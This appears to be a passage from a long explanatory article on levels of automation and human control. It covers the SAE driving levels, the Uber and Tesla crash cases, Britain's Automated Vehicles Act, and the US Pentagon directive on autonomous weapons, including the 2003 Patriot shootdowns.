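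Levels can also be hard to assign to real work. In a nuclear study from 1998, a team of experts classified six realistic scenarios by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the labels against records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. They could arrive at almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

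Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that practitioners have had similar trouble. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, then dropped the definitions because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings reviewing the idea of levels asked whether anyone found it useful, and nobody said yes.

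David Kaber, who worked with Endsley on the 1999 experiment, accepted much of the criticism but wanted to refine levels rather than discard them, arguing that they were convenient and that designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a poor prediction useful. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) thought that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

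Sheridan's own answer, quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level* in Communications of the ACM, was that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". He thought some later scales, including the levels for driverless cars, didn't suit their setting. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) found at least one important level missing from the driverless-car scale. Sheridan's defence fits the 1978 scale better than the model he co-wrote in 2000, whose stated purpose was to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

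The criticisms apply most strongly to using levels to describe a whole system or predict how its operators will perform, and less to using them to describe one decision. Anyone who knows the hiring assistant's settings can tell whether a rejection letter needs approval or goes out unless somebody objects. People still build on the scale for such purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the idea of autonomy levels for AI agents back to Sheridan and Verplank, but makes autonomy only one of twelve dimensions in its risk score.

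### High automation with high human control

On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected this assumption and put automation and human control on separate axes. A piano has little automation and gives the player a great deal of control. An airbag has a lot of automation and gives people little control, which is necessary because nobody could decide to inflate one in time. A music box has little of either. A digital camera has a lot of both, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer composes the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings. Shneiderman wants designers to combine high automation with high human control wherever they can, and expects this to make systems more reliable and safer.

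The camera combines automation with control by the photographer partly because the two apply to different parts of the job. In the four-stage model, carrying out the action is highly automated, and choosing it is much less so. When a person and a computer reach different answers on the same decision, such as whether to reject a candidate, only one answer can be acted on, so the difference between levels 5 and 6 still matters.

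Separate axes make it easier to see improvements that wouldn't change the assistant's level. The vendor could let the recruiter set how much each job requirement counts, watch the ranking change as she does so, and click on a score to see the passages in the CV behind it. The assistant would do as much of the work as before, but she would have more control over the result. Unlike a photographer, who can delete a bad picture, she can't take back a rejection letter once the candidate has read it, so she would need to use those controls before the letters go out.

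## Driving: the SAE levels

How much of the driving a car does itself is usually described using six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. SAE first published the levels in 2014 in a document called J3016, which adapted an earlier list by a German government institute. Car makers, lawmakers and courts now use them, although SAE describes them as technical rather than legal and J3016 imposes no requirements.

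The current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the ISO copy (ISO/SAE, 2021) as current but under review.

### How a feature gets its level

J3016 classifies features, such as lane centring or automatic parking, and not whole cars. One car might offer a Level 2 feature for motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. The definitions rest on three terms:

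- The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Deciding where and when to travel isn't part of it.
- The *fallback* is the response when something breaks or the car is leaving the conditions that the feature can handle. A person may take over the driving, or a person or the system may bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.
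- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that engineers designed the feature for, such as dry motorways, or a military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph.

Anyone who knows how the maker intends a feature to work can then find its level with five questions:

1. Does it continuously control steering or speed? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If it controls only one, it is Level 1.
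3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Can it always perform the fallback itself? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
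| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | User | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only briefly. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to other traffic.

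The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to the person in the driver's seat. At Level 2 she is still driving, even if her hands are off the wheel, and has to watch the road. She is on the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since the car carries on if she does nothing. At Level 3 she may stop watching, but she has to take over when the car prompts her to. She also has to react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without a prompt. SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for it.

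### Design intent and other rules that people miss

SAE calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, because a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated feature. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather would be much harder to build. But the levels aren't purely nominal, since the system's share of the work never falls as the number rises, which makes it natural to read them as a ranking.

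SAE acknowledges that the scale combines the division of work with the conditions in which a feature operates. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions. "Level 4" alone could mean a parking feature or a city taxi, so an accurate description also has to include the operational design domain.

There are no fractional SAE levels. A feature that can pull over by itself in most situations, but not on a bridge with no hard shoulder, is Level 3 rather than Level 3.5 or "partial" Level 4, because a person must still be ready to take over.

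J3016's most important rule is that the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. No test can establish the level. A user who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still has the role of taking over, even though she can't perform it. A feature intended to be Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver supervises it constantly. The level therefore describes the feature's intended design rather than how people behave in practice.

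A vehicle's level can change if its design depends on remote staff. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gave an example in a 2021 interview with SAE International. A driverless taxi gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and contacts its operations centre. The taxi is Level 3 if a person there steers it round with a joystick, but Level 4 if the person only sends instructions and the taxi does the driving.

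J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". Roboticists use it for systems that can make decisions independently, though a car may rely on outside communication for important functions. Lawyers use it for self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its users' commands. Some people apply the word only to Level 5 and others to every level. SAE also discourages "self-driving" and prefers "driving automation".

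### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber was developing the system for driverless taxis but had an operator behind the wheel during tests. SAE classifies a test car's system by the level it is designed to reach, so this one was Level 4 even though its safety depended on the operator.

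The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It went back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
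| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle again, now directly in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

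Uber built in the delay because its system was prone to false alarms, and sudden braking for a hazard that isn't there can itself cause a crash. The system held back for a second while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to act, but it didn't alert her during that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its braking would have prevented 17 of them.

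The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. A television talent show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, and traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The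 NTSB also mentioned Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within a couple of weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had sold its self-driving division by then.

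### The moral crumple zone

Two years before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish had coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator nearest to a failure protects the technology by taking the blame, even though she had only limited control over its behavior. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the machines had made those mistakes more likely.

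The criminal case fits this pattern. Only Vasquez was convicted, though she didn't write the software that kept losing track of Herzberg, add the delay, disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking or remove the second operator. Experiments on monitoring had long suggested that people lose concentration when they watch a mostly reliable machine, and a company that relies on someone to do this can reasonably be expected to plan for lapses.

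But she did have a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and the NTSB thought she could have braked in time. The idea of a moral crumple zone is a complaint about how people distribute blame, and it can apply even when the operator is partly at fault. It is more persuasive against the prosecutors' decisions than against the NTSB, which criticised Uber at length.

J3016 would have been little help in assigning responsibility. "Level 4" correctly describes the taxi Uber wanted to build, in which nobody would need to watch the road, but not the tests, during which somebody had to watch it constantly.

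### Benavides v. Tesla

A later case tested whether a driver's responsibility at Level 2 frees the manufacturer from liability. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

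Both sides accepted most of the facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot controlled steering and speed, but as a Level 2 system it required McGee to watch the road. The order says SAE "designated" it Level 2, but SAE doesn't classify products; under J3016, the manufacturer does. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it didn't warn him or brake. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up.

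Tesla also had evidence that McGee often failed to pay attention. Autopilot switched itself off after repeated signs of inattention, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

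The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to motorways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. In SAE's terms, Tesla had described an operational design domain without enforcing it. Under J3016, Level 3 and Level 4 features are expected to prevent use outside their domain, but Level 2 features are not.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge let two main theories of defective design go to trial, that Autopilot could be used on unsuitable roads and that it did too little to make drivers pay attention. For years Tesla had checked for a hand on the wheel by measuring the force on it, and some owners had fooled the check with a wedged orange. An expert for the victims argued that locking the driver out of Autopilot for longer after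 each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate a victim:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

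McGee had already settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator, that McGee ignored clear warnings, and that manufacturers would hesitate to add safety features if they had to pay when reckless drivers misused them. Tesla's case has some merit, because the victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot. But the comparison with other cars answers the complaint about braking better than the complaints that Autopilot was allowed on that road and that McGee wasn't locked out for long enough. Tesla could have addressed either of those without inventing a better emergency brake, though it is harder to know whether doing so would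 have prevented the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, Electrek reports, and want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla should owe no punitive damages, since the jury found McGee mainly responsible. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla.

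McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had chosen the speed and had his foot on the accelerator, and the jury found fault with Tesla as well. The case also shows that knowing a system's level resolves little in court. Everyone agreed that Autopilot was Level 2 and that McGee was the driver, but the jury still had to decide whether Tesla had designed the system well enough for the way drivers were likely to use it.

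### Criticisms of the levels

Level 3 is the most controversial level, because it allows people to stop paying attention and then relies on them to take over. J3016 requires the car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the user to take over. That may be long enough to grab the wheel, but not always to work out what is going on. Wendling responds that a Level 3 car must deal with every urgent danger itself and hand over only when there is time. If cars worked like that, the objection would be much weaker. But J3016's own examples of a user taking over include a burst tyre, which leaves little time for a handover. If the user doesn't respond, the car may be able to stop in its lane, but J3016 doesn't require this.

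Names and marketing are another problem. Tesla once released a video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee knew that he was responsible for driving but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Harms and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" rather than "assist". Suppliers have also advertised "Level 2-plus" systems, which Wendling says don't exist. She accepts that "marketing people will play games with names" but argues that J3016 is for engineers, and that a company that exaggerates will face lawsuits and complaints from competitors.

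Those pressures have had mixed results. California's motor vehicle regulator ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there. But in October 2026, a federal appeals court undid a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

A manufacturer can also have a reason to choose too low a level. California's rules for testing automated cars, which require permits and crash reports, apply only from Level 3 up. Tesla told the state that its "Full Self-Driving" software for city streets was Level 2, because a driver had to supervise it, and so the rules didn't apply. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman objected in 2022 that Tesla was testing a system it intended to work without supervision. They cited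 J3016's rule that having a test driver doesn't lower a feature's level. Tesla answered that the finished product would also need supervision. Both sides agreed about what the software did on the road, so the dispute was over Tesla's intentions, which an outsider can't observe.

SAE still has a reasonable case for classifying by intention, because a purely behavioural test would have to cover every road and every kind of failure, and a car's level could change each time it made a mistake. Wendling defends J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is at least complete and consistent, and argues that its critics need its vocabulary to make their criticisms. This is a good defence of J3016 as a set of definitions, but it is weaker when a regulator uses the levels to decide which companies must report their crashes, since the company then chooses the level that determines its own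 duties.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the SAE levels. Its main legal distinction is between features that help a driver and features that drive, and the government decides through authorisation which side a vehicle falls on. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The official safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

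The Act assigns responsibility to named roles. Each authorised vehicle has an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the feature needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the *user-in-charge*. She can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the feature is on, but she must be fit to drive and must take over when the feature signals her to. If the feature doesn't need such a person, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

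| Situation | Person's role under J3016 | Main responsibility for the driving in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 feature | Driver | Driver |
| Authorised Level 3 feature | Fallback-ready user | Authorised self-driving entity, until the time for taking over runs out |
| Authorised Level 4 taxi with no driver | Passenger | Authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator for the journey |

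J3016 and the Act treat a sleeping user differently. Under J3016, she keeps the fallback role, and the classification goes no further. Under the Act, she loses her protection from prosecution if she fails to take over in the time allowed, but the vehicle must also be able to deal safely with her failure, so the manufacturer can't get a feature authorised by assuming that she will always wake up.

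The regulator can fine the entity or suspend its authorisation if its vehicles break traffic rules. Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or by providing false safety information. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance feature in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive unsupervised. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove a defect in the software.

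The Act would have treated both Vasquez and McGee as ordinary drivers in the two American crashes. Vasquez was employed to watch the road and intervene, so the Uber wouldn't have counted as driving itself. The rules on marketing might have applied to the way Tesla promoted Autopilot, but the Act protects users only once a vehicle no longer needs anyone to monitor it. That excludes people who supervise test cars and Level 2 features, who are the most likely to become moral crumple zones.

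The government planned to allow driverless taxi trials from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how the Act works in an ordinary crash.

### Level 3 cars and driverless taxis in 2026

Level 3 has had trouble finding buyers. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 feature called Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and later offered it in California and Nevada. Drivers could look away from the road on certain motorways, at up to 95 km/h in Germany. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, citing weak demand, and promoted a Level 2 system that also works in cities. But China had approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

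Driverless taxis have grown much faster. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had reported 250,000 a week the previous autumn. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Judging by these numbers, cars that never need their passengers' help have been easier to sell than cars that occasionally do, even though a Level 4 taxi has to handle every failure itself.

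When no driver is on board, the company is responsible for the driving, and the fallback can also fail. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

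Smaller offences have also been awkward to enforce. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. The state had already passed a law, due to take effect in July 2026, that lets officers issue a notice to the company instead.

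## Weapons: the US directive on autonomy

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, classifies its own weapons, as car makers assign SAE levels to their own features. J3016 doesn't require anyone to approve a car maker's choice of level, but a weapon's class determines whether senior officials must approve the weapon before full development begins. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012, the same year the Defense Science Board advised it to stop using levels of autonomy.

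The department revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A larger change may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable and asked what the Pentagon was doing to protect American troops and allies from unintended harm. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

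### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it as the thing to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one that lets the operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

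| Class | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | The Phalanx gun in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Israel's Harpy drone |

The classes roughly correspond to having a human in, on or out of the loop. But the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas people who rank weapons by autonomy often treat them as intermediate.

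A weapon's sophistication does not determine whether it is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their signals and destroys them without anyone having chosen the particular radar. That arguably makes it autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 were far more advanced. They could adjust their flight path after losing radio contact, and recognise and prioritise targets with onboard AI, but they were semi-autonomous because operators selected the final targets on their screens.

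The directive lets an operator select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to choose among its members. Selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank, is too broad. Just Security describes a hard case in which a swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

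A weapon's classification also depends on how its crew intends to use it. A "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to the target after launch, is semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that its sensor will detect only the target they chose. The same missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous if the crew fired it into an area to attack whatever it found there. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit more than one class depending on their operating mode.

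The directive partly deals with this by requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. If the hiring assistant were a weapon, having direct mode in its menu would therefore make it autonomous, even if the company always used review mode.

An outsider may be unable to tell which mode a weapon was used in. In 2021 a United Nations report described attacks by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones on retreating forces in Libya, with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

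### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the testing, the controls, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use restarts the approval process.

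The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

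A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base is exempt from senior review, but the same gun would need that review if the military intended it to select attacking soldiers as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons.

The directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

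It is hard to judge how well that scrutiny works. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Later in 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

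Mark Gubrud (2015) objected to the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons because he thought it permitted weapons meant to kill people as long as an operator nominally selected the targets. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and prioritise targets for the operator. The exemption is harder to defend if she only confirms those targets than if she examines each one.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

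Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones, must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require anyone to approve each attack or be able to call the weapon back. According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to launch a weapon, what it may look for and how long it may search.

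The directive attaches some definite requirements to the phrase. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and stop the attack or request instructions if it can't. Its controls must clearly show what the operator has to do and what the machine will do. The department must test the weapon against realistic enemies and train its operators, who must obey the law of war.

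Fixing one level of human judgment for every situation would be impractical because the time available varies. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while officers planning a raid may have days, so a rule suited to the raid could leave the crew unable to defend the ship in time. But a flexible standard makes it hard to show that a weapon fails, since two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the level of judgment was appropriate and the directive gives them no way to settle it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, including the question of who is accountable for harm. The directive makes military personnel responsible for their use of AI, but doesn't specify how responsibility is divided between the officer who launches a weapon, the officials who approved it and the company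 that made it.

A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that officials building AI-enabled weapons and other projects didn't always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Three senses of autonomy

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and explained the revised one line by line for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). In 2015 he and Horowitz, then an academic, published an introduction to autonomous weapons in which they argued that people use "autonomy" for three different things:

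- *The human's role*: whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.
- *The machine's complexity*: whether it follows a simple rule, like a thermostat, or works out its own way to reach a goal. People often call simple machines "automatic" and complex ones "autonomous".
- *The task*: which job the machine does by itself, such as steering, navigating or choosing what to attack.

A machine's need for human involvement, its complexity and the task it performs vary independently. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a landmine. Once set, both work without human involvement and use simple mechanical switches, but the landmine's switch determines when it explodes. A drone that flies itself home is autonomous in navigation but may still need an operator's command to fire.

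The directive classifies weapons by the human's role in one task, selecting and engaging targets, and not by the machine's complexity. Much of the public argument mixes all three. For example, a campaigner might say that autonomous weapons would be dangerously unpredictable, and an admiral might reply that the navy has used them safely since 1980. Both could be right, because the campaigner means complex machines that may do things their makers didn't foresee, while the admiral means the Phalanx, which is fairly simple. Similarly, the existence of self-flying drones doesn't justify letting drones choose targets, because flying and choosing targets are different tasks with different consequences.

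Separating the three senses makes clear that a simple weapon can be dangerous because nobody can stop it in time, and that a complex one can be dangerous even if a person approves every shot, since that person may not understand why the weapon selected the target. It won't resolve disagreements about what militaries should build.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer tracks objects on radar and classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to give the order to fire, and in automatic mode the system can fire by itself while the crew watches. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

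On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The Tornado didn't respond to the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

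The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

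On 2 April another Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), there was no missile, and interference between radars may have produced the track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it then fired without a further order. Its missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

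The directive's categories did not exist at the time, but under them the weapon used against the Tornado would have been semi-autonomous and the one used against the F/A-18 operator-supervised autonomous. Requiring a person to order the shot did not protect the Tornado, because the weapon's crew had little to go on except the computer's classification. In the F/A-18 case, the people in charge seem to have misunderstood what the machine would do next, and clearer controls might have prevented that mistake.

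A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms in such a war, compared with nine real missiles. The task force wanted more involvement by operators, better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace. Both investigations focused more on equipment, training and procedures than on individual mistakes.

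Patriot would probably not need senior review under today's directive if the military used it only to defend bases against sudden attacks. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside. An exempt system must still meet the general requirements for testing, training and clear controls, which are more relevant to what went wrong in 2003 than which officials approved the system.

### Broad and narrow definitions

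The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also focuses on what it calls the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, such as the heat and shape of a vehicle. The person who activated it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

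Some governments have preferred definitions based on the machine's abilities. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any, but almost any other country could have said the same. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons, and urged it to adopt one. China proposed in 2018 that a lethal autonomous weapon must have at least five features: it kills, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it attacks indiscriminately, and it goes on learning in ways that exceed human expectations.

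The definitions give very different answers for existing weapons:

| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered |
| ICRC, 2021 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way |
| Britain, 2011 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

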